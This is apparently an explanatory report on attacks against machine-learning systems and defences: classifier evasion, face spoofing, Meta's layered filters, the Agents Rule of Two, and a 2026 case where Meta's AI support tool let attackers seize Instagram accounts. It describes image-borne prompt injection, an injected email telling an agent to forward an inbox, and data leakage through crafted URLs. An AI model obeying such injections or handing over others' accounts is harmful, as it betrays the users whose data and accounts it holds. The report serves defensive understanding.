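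People are more useful here than in the first case. Viewers can report a picture they recognise, and a human reviewer will see at once what it shows. The site's operators can also learn from attacks they have already seen. Gilmer and colleagues praise an earlier spam filter that Sculley and colleagues designed to handle the misspelled words spammers were using at the time. But viewers' reports come after publication, and an hour online may be enough to do the harm.

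In the third threat model, a troll wants to get any forbidden picture onto the site and has many accounts. He doesn't need to edit anything. If the classifier misses 2% of banned pictures, he can upload 100 different ones, and the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If the site's engineers halve the miss rate to 1%, which might take a year, the troll's chance falls to 63%. If they instead leave the classifier as it is and stop him after five attempts, his chance falls to 10%. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent, and a troll who learned from each refusal would do better. So the site should work mainly on the accounts, by making them harder to open in bulk, limiting how fast new ones can post and closing those that break the rules. Meta has built its filters in layers partly for this reason.

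A site will probably face all three attackers to some degree, and it can combine the defences against them. But money is limited, and a site that had planned only for the first attacker would have spent it on the least likely threat.

### What an attack costs

Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to include the cost of the attack and of the defence. Research papers usually measure an attack's cost by counting queries, which can mislead. In the phishing contest, the winners made 320 queries and the third-place contestant made 608. But the winners' attack took up to 84 person-days (two people for 42 days), while the third-place contestant, working alone, took 12.

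That is an upper limit, because the days run from the start of the contest to each team's last submission, and nobody recorded hours of work. The winners submitted nothing until day 31, so it's unclear how much they worked before then.

The public scoreboard also affected the result. From day 12 everyone could see that 608 queries was the number to beat, which gave later teams a reason to use fewer queries that the third-placed contestant never had. The fourth-placed team apparently automated its attack, which took 9,982 queries but perhaps less human effort. It ranked low because of the scoring rules, but a real fraudster might well have preferred its method.

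A fairer estimate would add the price of the queries to the price of the labour:

cost = (queries × price per query) + (hours × price per hour).

If a query costs a tenth of a cent, 9,982 queries cost about $10, and labour is nearly the whole cost of the attack. If each query uses up a fake account worth 50 cents, the same attack costs almost $5,000 before labour, while the winners' 320 queries cost $160. A site under attack has some control over the price per query, which is another reason for the photo site to concentrate on accounts.

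In an earlier contest, in 2020, the winning defender anticipated the attackers' capabilities but not their strategy. Contestants first built malware detectors and then tried to get 50 malicious programs past them. Quiring and colleagues won the defence round with a detector that included a layer against attackers who query it repeatedly, and it stopped 77% of the malware submitted. Ceschin and colleagues nevertheless got all 50 programs past every detector, mainly by hiding the malware inside another program.

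### MITRE ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy

Companies can start their lists of attacks from ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public catalogue maintained by MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation. ATLAS groups attackers' methods by purpose. Version 2026.07 has 16 of these purposes, which MITRE calls tactics, such as gathering information, gaining access, avoiding detection and stealing data.

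Fourteen of the 16 tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary hacking. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it (for example, by training a surrogate), are specific to AI. This fits recent attacks, in which criminals often targeted the software around the model. The newest tactic, from October 2025, covers attackers who move from one part of a company's AI systems to another. According to its description, agents make attractive targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user's account.

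ATLAS grades each technique by the evidence behind it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research setting. "Demonstrated" is the next grade up, and "Realized" is for techniques that attackers have used in real attacks. The grades help a company separate laboratory results from known attacks, but they don't measure likelihood. For example, ATLAS grades searching preprints for details of a company's models as Demonstrated but searching journals for the same details as only Feasible, although attackers can clearly read journals.

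MITRE also applies the catalogue to particular products. In February, it mapped attacks on the OpenClaw agent step by step to find the techniques that attackers depend on most, since blocking one of those would stop several attacks (MITRE, 2026). It has since written code that lets defenders rehearse attacks, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot, and plans to release it publicly (MITRE, 2026).

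NIST's 2025 taxonomy is closer to the four elements. It classifies attacks by the type of model, when in the model's life they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This makes it better than ATLAS for describing a single attack precisely, while ATLAS is better for following an attacker from one step to the next.

For the photo site, the NIST scheme would classify all three attacks as evasion and distinguish the attackers by what they know and can do. In ATLAS, the entries for an attack with a surrogate model would include looking up published research on the site's models, training the surrogate, crafting the altered picture and opening accounts. Opening accounts has little to do with machine learning, so a team that thought only about the classifier could easily leave it out.

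## How are vision and face-recognition systems spoofed?

An outsider can fool a vision system by changing the picture, changing the scene in front of the camera, or replacing the camera's output. If he can upload files, he can query the service many times and learn from its answers. He can also train a substitute model, find pictures that fool it, and send them to the real service. If the system takes its own pictures, he has to alter a physical object, such as a road sign or a pair of glasses, or show the camera a false face, such as a photograph or a mask. On a device he controls, he can bypass the camera and feed false video to the software. He can also put instructions in a picture to manipulate models that process both pictures and text.

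The best-known experiments date from 2016 to 2019. Their success rates are history, but the methods explain what companies now have to test for.

### Training a substitute

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without seeing the models or their training data. They could only submit pictures and read the labels returned.

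Their attacker starts with a few typical pictures, such as ten examples of each handwritten digit. He has the target label them and trains his own model on the answers. From each picture x he then makes a new one,

x + λ × sign(J),

where J measures how the substitute's score for that label changes with each pixel, and λ is the size of the step. This moves the picture in a direction in which the substitute's answer changes quickly, so the target's label for it is especially informative. He sends off the new pictures, retrains the substitute and repeats the process. The collection doubles each time, so 100 pictures become 800 after three rounds. Papernot and colleagues also tried making new pictures with random noise, but the substitutes failed to learn from them.

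The attacker then submits adversarial examples made against the substitute. After about 800 queries to each service, Amazon's classifier got 96.19% of the altered pictures wrong and Google's got 88.94% wrong. A third service, MetaMind, misclassified 84.24%.

The researchers attacked models they had trained themselves on handwritten digits, using software that Amazon and Google rented out for training models on a customer's own data. They did not attack either company's own image products, and they counted any wrong answer from a model as a success. The results therefore do not show that an outsider could have misled Google's photo search at the same rate.

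The substitute model need not resemble the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that adversarial examples carry over between very different types of model, including neural networks and decision trees. The substitutes for Amazon's and Google's models used logistic regression, a simple method. Some defences of the time made the target's gradient harder to use, but did little against an attacker who used another model's gradient.

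Pictures made to fool one model are less likely to fool another when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. In a 2017 experiment, Liu and colleagues made such pictures without first querying the commercial service Clarifai, and only 18% of them fooled it.

### Learning from a service's answers

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked Google's Cloud Vision, a service that labels pictures using a model Google trained on large amounts of its own data. The researchers had no inside knowledge of the model and tried to make it return a specific wrong label.

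They used no substitute and estimated the target's gradient from its answers. Testing each number in a 299 × 299 colour picture separately would take two queries per number, or

2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406

queries for a single step. Ilyas and colleagues instead added a pattern of random noise to the whole picture, asked for the score, subtracted the same pattern and asked again. If the wanted label scored higher with the noise added than with it subtracted, the pattern pointed roughly the right way. Averaging over n noisy pictures gives

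gradient ≈ (1/σn) × Σ δᵢ F(x + σδᵢ),

where δᵢ is a noise pattern, σ its strength and F the score of the wanted label. They used 50 noisy pictures per step.

The method was tested on a public image classifier, with each pixel value changed by at most 5% of its range. The tests varied how much of the classifier's output the attacker could see.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
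|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2,700,000 |

If the system doesn't return a score, the attacker can submit 50 copies of the picture, each with slight noise added, and use the number that still get the wanted label as a substitute score. Each substitute score takes 50 queries, which is why the last row needs about 50 times as many queries as the one above.

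Hiding the scores therefore makes the attack more expensive but doesn't stop it. Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price the three attacks would cost about $22, $113 and $6,500. Few people would pay $6,500 to mislabel a single photograph, but an attacker might if he could reuse the picture many times.

Cloud Vision returned a varying number of labels, with scores that were not probabilities, and Google published no full list of possible labels. Ilyas and colleagues began with a photograph of a dog that the service labelled correctly. They then blended in a photograph of skiers step by step, adjusting the picture each time so that "dog" stayed among the labels. The final picture looked like the skiers, but Cloud Vision labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. They allowed changes up to twice as large as in the other tests. They demonstrated the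 attack on only one picture, so the result gives no success rate for Google's service.

The attack soon became easier. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) repeatedly chose a random direction from a fixed set and added it to the picture or subtracted it. They wrote the program in fewer than 20 lines of code and also demonstrated it on Cloud Vision.

None of this evidence covers Google's current products. But a labelling service has to give paying customers reliable answers, so it cannot hide its decisions the way an unseen filter can.

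### Printing the picture

In these attacks, the attacker controls every pixel. A camera adds blur, glare and odd angles, which might wipe out a subtle change. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested whether this happens by printing altered pictures on an office printer, photographing the pages with a phone and giving the cropped photographs to an image classifier. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model. They took the photographs in ordinary indoor lighting, with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page.

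They compared three ways of making the changes. The "fast" method takes one large step along the gradient, while the iterative method takes many small steps. The "least likely class" method also takes small steps, but towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. In the tests below, no pixel value changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and each test used 102 randomly chosen pictures.

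| Method | Altered files classified correctly | Photographs of altered prints | Photographs of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The least likely class method was almost perfect on digital files but by far the weakest on printed images, because its changes depended on exact pixel values and the camera destroyed many of them. The cruder fast method worked as well on prints as on files. The classifier got about two-thirds of its prints wrong, but it also got a fifth of the unaltered prints wrong, so the attack itself caused errors on somewhat less than two-thirds of the prints.

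An attacker who can choose which picture to alter succeeds more often. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the test with pictures that the classifier confidently got right before the alteration and confidently got wrong after it. With the fast method, the classifier recognised only 5.1% of the photographs.

The experiment showed that adversarial changes can still work when viewed through a camera, even if their designer did not account for the camera. It did not involve a deployed product or a moving camera. Later researchers did design for the camera, and a pair of glasses is the clearest example.

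### Glasses that change who you are

Sharif (2019), in *Practical Inference-Time Attacks Against Machine-Learning Systems and a Defense Against Them*, describes face-recognition experiments that he and his colleagues first published in 2016. They printed coloured patterns on glossy paper and stuck them to ordinary glasses frames, for about 22 cents a pair. Some patterns were for "dodging", or making the system mistake the wearer for any other person, and others were for impersonating a particular person.

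The researchers chose glasses because changes to the whole face were too small to survive printing. In a digital image, they could fool the model by changing the face's pixel values by an average of 1.7 out of 255, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9. People also notice heavy make-up, while glasses look natural and let the wearer deny trying to fool the system.

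To find a pattern r for impersonation, they minimised

Σ Loss(x + r, target) + κ₁ × TV(r) + κ₂ × NPS(r).

The sum runs over a set of photographs x of the wearer, so that one pattern works across slight changes of pose and expression. TV is large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, because a camera would not capture such differences well. NPS is large when the pattern uses colours that the printer cannot reproduce. κ₁ and κ₂ set the weights of TV and NPS.

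The attacker had full knowledge of the model. Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with neutral expressions. They attacked one model that knew 10 people and another that knew 143. Dodging worked in at least 80% of the images for every wearer. Impersonation was much less even:

| Wearer and target | People the model knew | Taken for the target | Taken for the target with high confidence |
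|---|---|---|---|
| A as Milla Jovovich | 10 | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| B as C | 10 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| C as Clive Owen | 10 | 16.13% | 0% |
| A as John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| B as Colin Powell | 143 | 16.22% | 0% |
| C as Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, the systems reject any match below a set confidence, a rule that a real operator might use. The rule stopped both weak attacks but neither perfect one. It also made the systems reject about 8% of genuine matches, so an operator could not simply keep raising the threshold.

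Sharif also tried a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial face-recognition service. The researchers had trained it on ten people, and it returned its three most likely matches with scores. They started with 25 randomly coloured pairs of glasses and used the scores to improve them. All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, averaging between 25 and 134 queries. In the easiest case, the first 25 random pairs were apparently enough. Face++ allowed 50,000 free queries a month, so its limit did not hinder the attack.

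That test used altered image files rather than printed glasses. The work therefore demonstrated a physical attack with full knowledge of the system and a digital attack with almost no knowledge of it, but not a physical attack on a commercial system by an outsider.

Later experiments narrowed that gap. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an attack that projects patterns of light onto faces. Researchers tested it with 50 people against two open-source systems and one commercial system, both with and without inside knowledge of the systems. Other researchers put patterns on hats and clothing. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes stickers on the forehead or glasses that made ArcFace, a leading public model, misidentify the wearer as someone else.

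A wearer still has to get a pattern made and keep it working as the light and angle change. A thief with a stolen phone has the simpler option of holding up a picture of its owner to unlock it.

### How Android measures spoofing

Google is unusual in publishing a limit on how often a spoof may succeed on Android devices. Phone makers have to meet Android's requirements for their devices to count as compatible.

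The usual measure of accuracy, the false acceptance rate, is the chance that a phone unlocks for a randomly chosen stranger. It is a poor measure of resistance to attack because it doesn't account for an active attacker (Android Developers Blog, 2018). Google therefore added the spoof acceptance rate, which is how often the phone accepts an imitation of its owner, such as a photograph, a voice recording or a fingerprint mould.

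Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* sorts face, iris and fingerprint systems into three classes, of which Class 3 is the strongest.

| | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoof acceptance rate, all types of fake | 0–7% | 7–20% | 20–30% |
| Highest rate for any one type of fake | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False acceptance rate | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Longest time before the phone requires a PIN, pattern or password | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
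| Use in other apps | Can confirm the user's identity and release an app's protected keys | Can confirm identity but not release keys | None |

Classes 1 and 2 also require the PIN, pattern or password after four hours of inactivity or three failed attempts. A Class 1 face unlock can open the phone, but a banking app cannot rely on it.

Testers first look for the phone's weakest point. For face unlock, they use printed photographs, photographs and videos on a screen, and 3D-printed masks. They cut a photograph along the outline of the face, bend it at the cheeks to suggest depth, and cut eye holes so that they can blink behind it. They may also change the lighting or smudge the lens. Then they move the fake up, down and sideways in steps of 10 degrees and note where it works best. A fake counts only if the phone would have accepted it as the owner had its anti-spoofing checks been switched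 off.

After that they use each fake in its best position, against at least ten enrolled people and with at least ten attempts per person:

spoof acceptance rate = successful unlocks ÷ all attempts × 100%.

If a test uses ten people with ten attempts each, seven unlocks give a rate of 7%, and an eighth would put the phone over the limit for Class 3. A test this small is too imprecise to grade a phone reliably. Android recommends 385 attempts per person and says this leaves a margin of five percentage points, so a phone measured at 7% might really accept between 2% and 12% of fakes. That margin is rather pessimistic for 385 independent attempts, which would give about 2.5 points at a rate near 7%. But repeated attempts on the same face are not independent, and ten faces is a small sample.

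Even at the 7% limit, a Class 3 phone is 3,500 times as likely to accept a tested fake as a random stranger. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reported in 2023 that critics thought 7% was too high for a class that Google calls strong and wanted a limit closer to 1%.

The 40% limit in the second row seems the weaker point. The 7% covers all types of fake together, but a thief needs only the type that works best. Android strongly recommends that no single type exceed 7% in Class 3, but does not require it. On a Class 2 phone, a thief whose fake works 20% of the time has

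1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

as his chance of getting in within three attempts, if they are independent. With a fake that works 40% of the time, the chance is 78%. He also needs the phone and a good likeness of its owner, so most thieves will not get that far. An abusive partner or a flatmate could have both.

Android's test covers copies of the owner's face but excludes attacks that use lights or specially designed patterns, so the limits would not apply to Sharif's glasses either. Android says that nothing in principle rules out such attacks on face unlock that measures depth, but that nobody has yet shown them to work. It promises to revise the test if somebody does.

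### Feeding in false video

The tests above depend on the software receiving the camera's real signal. An attacker who can replace that signal with a digital picture doesn't need paper or a mask. A check for physical fakes may miss the picture because it has no photograph edge or screen glare.

Android handles this threat separately from the spoof tests. A system's pipeline, the path from the sensor to the decision, counts as secure if an attacker who has taken over the core of the phone's operating system still cannot read the raw biometric data or insert artificial data. Only Classes 2 and 3 require a secure pipeline, which is another reason not to let banking apps rely on Class 1.

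These rules protect a phone's owner from somebody else. They do much less for a bank that opens accounts remotely by asking applicants to film their faces. The applicant may be the attacker, and because he chooses the phone, he can run the bank's app on a modified device that presents a recording or a computer-generated face as live video. The bank's server receives only what the device sends, so the bank has to judge the video, the device and the account together. The spoof acceptance rate for the phone's own face unlock, however good, does not measure the bank's exposure to this attack.

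The distinction also matters when comparing products. A supplier can truthfully advertise that its face check rejects every mask in a laboratory test even if the check is still vulnerable to false video, because the test only put physical objects in front of a real camera.

### Pictures that carry instructions

A classifier that misreads a picture gives a wrong label. A language model that accepts pictures processes them together with the user's words, so text in a picture can act as a prompt injection.

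The simplest attack is to write an instruction in the picture, perhaps in small or pale letters that a person would overlook. An attacker with a copy of the model can also use its gradient to find faint changes to the picture that push the model towards a chosen reply without any readable words. The resizing trick of Xiao and colleagues suggests another way to hide text. If the system shrinks large pictures before the model reads them, a picture could look harmless to the user at full size and show an instruction only after it has shrunk.

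A filter that searches incoming text for suspicious phrases will miss all of these attacks. Reading the text in the picture helps against the first. It helps against the last only if the filter examines the shrunken version that the model receives, and it does not help against faint changes that contain no text.

Agents that operate a browser from screenshots are especially exposed, because each screenshot includes the advertisements, product photos and comments on the page, and any of these could contain an instruction.

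## How does Meta keep people from slipping past its filters?

In 2019, some Instagram users got nude photographs past the site's filter by placing dots or a grid over the bare skin. When Facebook, Instagram's owner (now called Meta), noticed, the users switched to other shapes and patterns, according to The Hustle's *Facebook’s plan to crack down on porn* (2020).

The trick took no knowledge of the model. A new pattern takes seconds to draw, but to block it, Facebook's engineers have to collect examples, retrain the filter and check that it hasn't started removing harmless pictures, such as those of polka-dot swimsuits.

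Meta has seen people mention breast cancer to evade its nudity detection systems, so it cannot simply train the systems to ignore every post that contains those words. Instead, it trains them on posts that human reviewers have confirmed as allowed or forbidden. But genuine posts about breast cancer are very rare on Instagram compared with forbidden nudity, so the systems have few examples to learn from. Meta's system removed a genuine breast cancer post by mistake.

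Facebook set up an AI red team under Cristian Canton to look for such weaknesses itself. Canton works on computer vision and adversarial machine learning and, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography, *Cristian Canton*, also managed teams that detect harmful content. His team looked for kinds of input that make a model fail, rather than the flaws in code that an ordinary red team looks for. For example, a post that mixes several languages might confuse the hate-speech filter. The Hustle expected the team to spend most of its time on deepfakes, convincing fake pictures and videos.

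RSA Conference's *Stefan Hermanek*, a biography of the team's product manager, describes the job as finding, measuring and improving the robustness of Facebook's "integrity systems", the software that enforces its rules. Joanna Bitton, an original member of the team, wrote AugLy, a library of programs that alter pictures, text, sound and video. InfoconDB's *Joanna Bitton* lists getting past classifiers among AugLy's uses. The same alterations are also useful for training filters. These biographies show the team's purpose but are poor evidence of how much it improved the filters.

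### The four layers

The nudity classifier is only the last part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, described that system in 2022 using the example of a spammer who posts a pornographic picture to get people to click on a link. The spammer has to get past four layers of defence, which they call automation, access, activity and application.

The automation layer checks whether a program is making the request. It covers reading as well as posting and works on visitors who haven't logged in, so it is Facebook's main defence against outsiders who copy its pages in bulk. It also stops attackers from sending the system thousands of slightly different pictures in a short time to learn from its answers.

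Users need an account to post, and the access layer checks whether they obtained it legitimately. Most malicious activity comes from fake or hijacked accounts. Some attackers use fake advertiser accounts or stolen access tokens, the digital keys that let an app act for a user.

The activity layer examines behaviour. Spammers can't make money by acting like ordinary users, so they differ in whom they contact, what they do and how fast they do it. Someone who sends the same link to 500 strangers in an hour can be detected whatever the picture shows.

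Only the application layer checks the content itself for nudity, hate speech, terrorism and other forbidden material. Most of the deep-learning models that researchers attack in their papers belong in this layer.

Facebook puts these classifiers last because the other checks work against many kinds of abuse at once. A network of fake accounts looks much the same whether it is spreading pornography or selling counterfeit sunglasses, and its owner can't hide it by editing a picture. If the first three layers work, most of the remaining abuse is small in scale and comes from real people. Their accounts and behaviour are normal, so Facebook can detect them only by their content. The Instagram users with the dots and grids were probably such people, in which case the first three layers would have done little to stop them.

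When a layer detects something, separate software decides how to respond. It may ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. As with other invisible systems, the attacker gets no reliable feedback. A spammer whose picture disappears usually can't tell which layer caught him, so he doesn't know whether to change the picture, slow down or buy new accounts.

Hiding the reason works less well against someone who has one picture to post. In *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge*, Douze, Tolias and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a user who uploads a banned image learns immediately whether Facebook has blocked it, and can alter it slightly and try again. A spammer with a thousand accounts needs to know why his posts fail, but someone with one picture only needs to know whether it is up, which he can check from a friend's phone. This difference explains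 why the two papers, both of which Facebook employees contributed to, seem to disagree about how much feedback an attacker gets.

### How much gets through?

Facebook's layers can be much stronger together than any one of them is alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that the automation, access, activity and application layers miss 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all four is

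0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.0024,

or 0.24%. Of a million attempts, 2,400 succeed. The best single layer would have let through 100,000.

In practice, the layers' misses are not independent, because an attack that beats one layer is often good at beating others. A spammer who takes over old accounts and posts by hand at a normal speed gives the first three layers little to detect. Those layers have no reason to flag an ordinary user who posts a nude photograph, so his chance of success is the 40% that the last layer misses.

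If 1% of the million attempts come from such users and the rest face the original odds, the successful attempts number

10,000 × 0.4 + 990,000 × 0.0024 = 4,000 + 2,376 = 6,376.

The overall miss rate has risen from 0.24% to 0.64%, and the ordinary users account for nearly two-thirds of it. In the worst case, every attack that the automation layer misses also gets past the other three layers, so 10% of attacks get through.

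Dependence between layers can also help Facebook. When an account looks suspicious at the access layer, but the evidence is too weak to block it, the activity layer can allow that account fewer actions, so an attacker who barely passes the first check faces a stricter second one.

Engineers can avoid assuming independence by measuring each layer only on the attacks that reach it. For example, they would measure the access layer's miss rate (say, 20%) only on attacks that got past the automation layer. Multiplying all the layers' miss rates then gives the correct overall miss rate, even if the misses aren't independent. That rate applies only to the mix of attackers in the test, and it would change if more of them started behaving like ordinary users.

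### Finding altered copies of known pictures

Once a moderator has banned a picture, Facebook can look for copies instead of judging each new upload from scratch. Matching copies is faster than retraining a classifier, and platforms used this method to take down copies of the Christchurch shooting live stream. According to Douze and colleagues, Facebook's software turns each upload into several fingerprints, which are codes or lists of numbers that summarise the picture. It then compares them with the fingerprints of hundreds of millions of images that moderators have already acted on.

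People who want to repost a banned picture therefore alter it. In June 2021 Facebook launched the Image Similarity Challenge, a public contest to find better ways of recognising altered copies. It gave contestants a reference set of one million pictures and, in each of two phases, 50,000 query pictures. Of these 50,000, 10,000 were altered copies of reference pictures and 40,000 had no match.

AugLy made about 60% of the altered copies, and human editors made the rest with ordinary photo software, spending about three minutes on each. For the final phase, the organisers added kinds of alteration that contestants had not seen, and gave contestants 48 hours and three submissions.

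Contestants could enter either of two tracks. In the matching track, they could compare pictures in any way they liked. In the descriptor track, they had to reduce each picture to at most 256 numbers, and the organisers' software compared only those. The descriptor method is less accurate but much easier to use on billions of pictures.

The score was micro average precision. The organisers sorted all of a contestant's claimed matches from most to least confident and calculated

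μAP = Σ p(i) × Δr(i),

where p(i) is the precision (the share of claimed matches that are correct) down to position i in the list, and Δr(i) is the increase in recall (the share of all true copies found) at that position. A perfect detector scores 1. Each false match reduces the score, and a confident false match reduces it most.

| Track | Best baseline before the contest | Best prize-winner | Best entry |
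|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Descriptor | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The baselines come from Douze and colleagues, and the final scores come from Schlauch's *Meet the winners of the Image Similarity Challenge*. The improvement is, if anything, greater than it looks, because the organisers measured the baselines on the easier first set of queries. The team TitanShield2 had the best descriptor entry but could not win a prize because it did not release its code.

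*Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hardest copies to recognise were pictures pasted into unrelated ones and pictures with most of their area cropped away. Even so, the winning matching entry, from the team VisionForce, found about half of the pictures that had only 6–12% remaining.

Calculated adversarial noise did relatively little harm. Papakipos and colleagues suggest this was because the noise targeted models other than the contestants' own, or because many contestants combined several models. The result fits the evidence from phishing pages that simple, visible edits are the more practical threat, although noise designed for the contestants' own models could have done much more harm.

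They also found that each extra alteration reduced accuracy by more than the one before. A detector might recognise a picture after a crop or after a colour change, but fail when someone makes both edits. Adding up the accuracy losses from separate edits would therefore underestimate what a determined user can do, for much the same reason that multiplying the layers' miss rates does.

A score of 0.83 does not mean that Facebook catches 83% of altered copies. The organisers deliberately made the alterations harder than those Facebook usually sees, so the score looks worse than everyday performance. But they also fixed the alterations in advance, so the contest did not test the retrying that Douze and colleagues describe, in which someone submits a picture, sees that the detector has caught it and tries another edit.

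Scale makes the task harder again. Douze and colleagues give the example of a detector that finds 6,000 of the 10,000 true copies and raises 1,500 false alarms, for a precision of 80%. With ten times as many reference pictures and no more true copies, it would raise about 15,000 false alarms, and precision would fall to

6,000 ÷ (6,000 + 15,000) ≈ 29%.

With 100 million reference pictures, the same arithmetic gives about 4%. Facebook acts only on high-confidence matches to avoid removing huge numbers of innocent pictures, and accepts that it will miss many altered copies.

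Heavy computing demands are another obstacle. VisionForce used 33 versions of its model and compared parts of pictures as well as whole ones. According to Papakipos and colleagues, the million reference pictures need about 900 gigabytes of memory, compared with one gigabyte for descriptors. Meta acknowledged in *Detecting manipulated images* (2021) that the contestants' methods were often too demanding to use directly at full scale. A later contest on video produced even higher scores. The best matching entry reached 0.92, according to DrivenData, which ran both contests. Videos contain more information than single pictures, which generally makes copies easier to recognise.

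Even perfect copy detection would not have solved the 2019 problem, because a new nude photograph has no match in Facebook's database until a moderator bans it. The classifier still has to detect it the first time.

### Limiting what an agent can do

An AI agent's mistake can be more serious than a filter letting a bad post through, because the agent might send somebody's private mail to a stranger. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) called prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models) and proposed limiting the damage instead of relying on the model to recognise every attack.

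The rule considers three properties that an agent may have during a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs, such as web pages or messages from strangers.
- B: it can access private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can communicate with the outside world or change something, for example by sending a message or making a payment.

An agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these. If it needs all three and can't start a new session with an empty memory in between, a person or some other reliable check must supervise it.

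Meta's example is an agent that manages a user's e-mail. A spammer sends a message telling the agent to forward him the contents of the inbox. The theft requires all three properties, because the agent has to read the spam (A), open the private mail (B) and send it out (C). Removing any one of them stops the theft, so the agent could read mail only from trusted senders, work on a test inbox with nothing private in it, or ask the user to approve each message to a new recipient.

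Each choice has a drawback for the user. An e-mail assistant that ignores strangers can't deal with a new customer, and one that works on a test inbox is useful only to its developers, so most people would presumably choose approval.

Meta also describes a travel assistant that searches the web and has access to the user's private details, but must get the user's approval before booking or paying for anything. The assistant may not visit web addresses it has made up, because an agent can leak data just by opening a page. If an injection makes it add the user's passport number to the end of an address on the attacker's site, the attacker can read the number in the site's logs.

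An agent may also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could research a question on the open web with no access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's files. An injection from the web might still be in its memory, but the agent could not send the files out. The developer would also have to stop the agent from changing the files, since property C covers changes as well as messages.

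The rule is attractive mainly because ordinary software can enforce it. A program that blocks all outgoing messages will block them no matter how persuasive the injection is. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a comment on a security blog, welcomed this kind of hard boundary and Meta's plain admission that the problem is unsolved. It complained that only a few months earlier, AI laboratories and app developers were still claiming they could fix prompt injection.

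Critics mainly object to the rule's reliance on human approval. Evoke Security (2025) called the rule a good starting point but said it was not enough, because asking users to approve actions shifts the burden to them, and experience shows that this fails. Users who are asked for approval many times a day learn to click "yes" out of habit. Meta concedes much of this criticism, since its own example of how the rule can fail is a user who blindly confirms a warning.

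The rule can also give a false sense of security. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule that labels every combination of two properties "Safe". In its text, Meta claims only that the rule prevents the worst consequences of prompt injection. An agent with properties A and B can still give its user a false summary of a document, and one with A and C could post spam from the user's machine. Property A is hard to remove completely, because a message from a trusted friend's account may have been sent by someone who broke into it.

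Some popular uses don't fit the rule. Meta mentions agents that work in the background, where stopping for approval would defeat the purpose, and says it is researching whether other AI agents could supervise them. That would save the user time, but if the supervising agent is also a language model and reads the same hostile text, the same injection might fool both.

Meta says the rule supplements older security principles, especially giving software no more access than it needs. By Meta's account, the rule does not solve the problem of excessive privileges, among other problems. Excessive privileges can do harm even without a hidden instruction, so companies also have to limit the access of tools such as the AI support assistant that attackers used in 2026 to take over Instagram accounts.

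## How did attackers use Meta's AI support tool to take over Instagram accounts?

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support tool to link a new e-mail address to someone else's account. The tool sent a reset code to the new address, and whoever received it could choose a new password and log in. Meta discovered this on 31 May and switched the tool off. On 5 June it notified state attorneys general and put the number of people affected at 20,225.

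### From launch to shutdown

Meta's users had long complained that they couldn't reach a person when something went wrong. In September 2024, some of them sued, alleging that the company did nothing for people who lost their accounts to hackers, because it had laid off most of its support team (*Class Action Complaint*, 2024). Meta intended the AI assistant to provide the help these users lacked.

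Sources disagree about when the assistant launched because Meta introduced it in stages. According to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), the company was testing it on Facebook by 4 December 2025 and began offering it on both services on 19 March 2026. Most reporters use the March date. The assistant could then reset passwords on Facebook, and Meta (2026) promised the same for Instagram "in the future". But Meta had also begun using it to help people locked out of either service in selected cases in the United States and Canada.

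The attackers probably used this last version. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls the abused tool "High Touch Support" and describes it as help for people locked out of Instagram.

The news site 404 Media reported that hackers had known about the flaw since March, according to MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026). Gizmodo reports that Meta's filing in Maine dates the start of the breach to 17 April. Both dates could be right if the hackers discussed the flaw for a few weeks before using it, but Meta has not explained how it arrived at its date.

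Many of the attackers wanted short usernames, such as common first names, which collectors buy. Thieves used to get these by phishing the owner or bribing a phone company's staff to hand over the owner's number, which was much harder than asking a chatbot. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the hackers who published a video of the method claimed to have helped take names worth more than half a million dollars.

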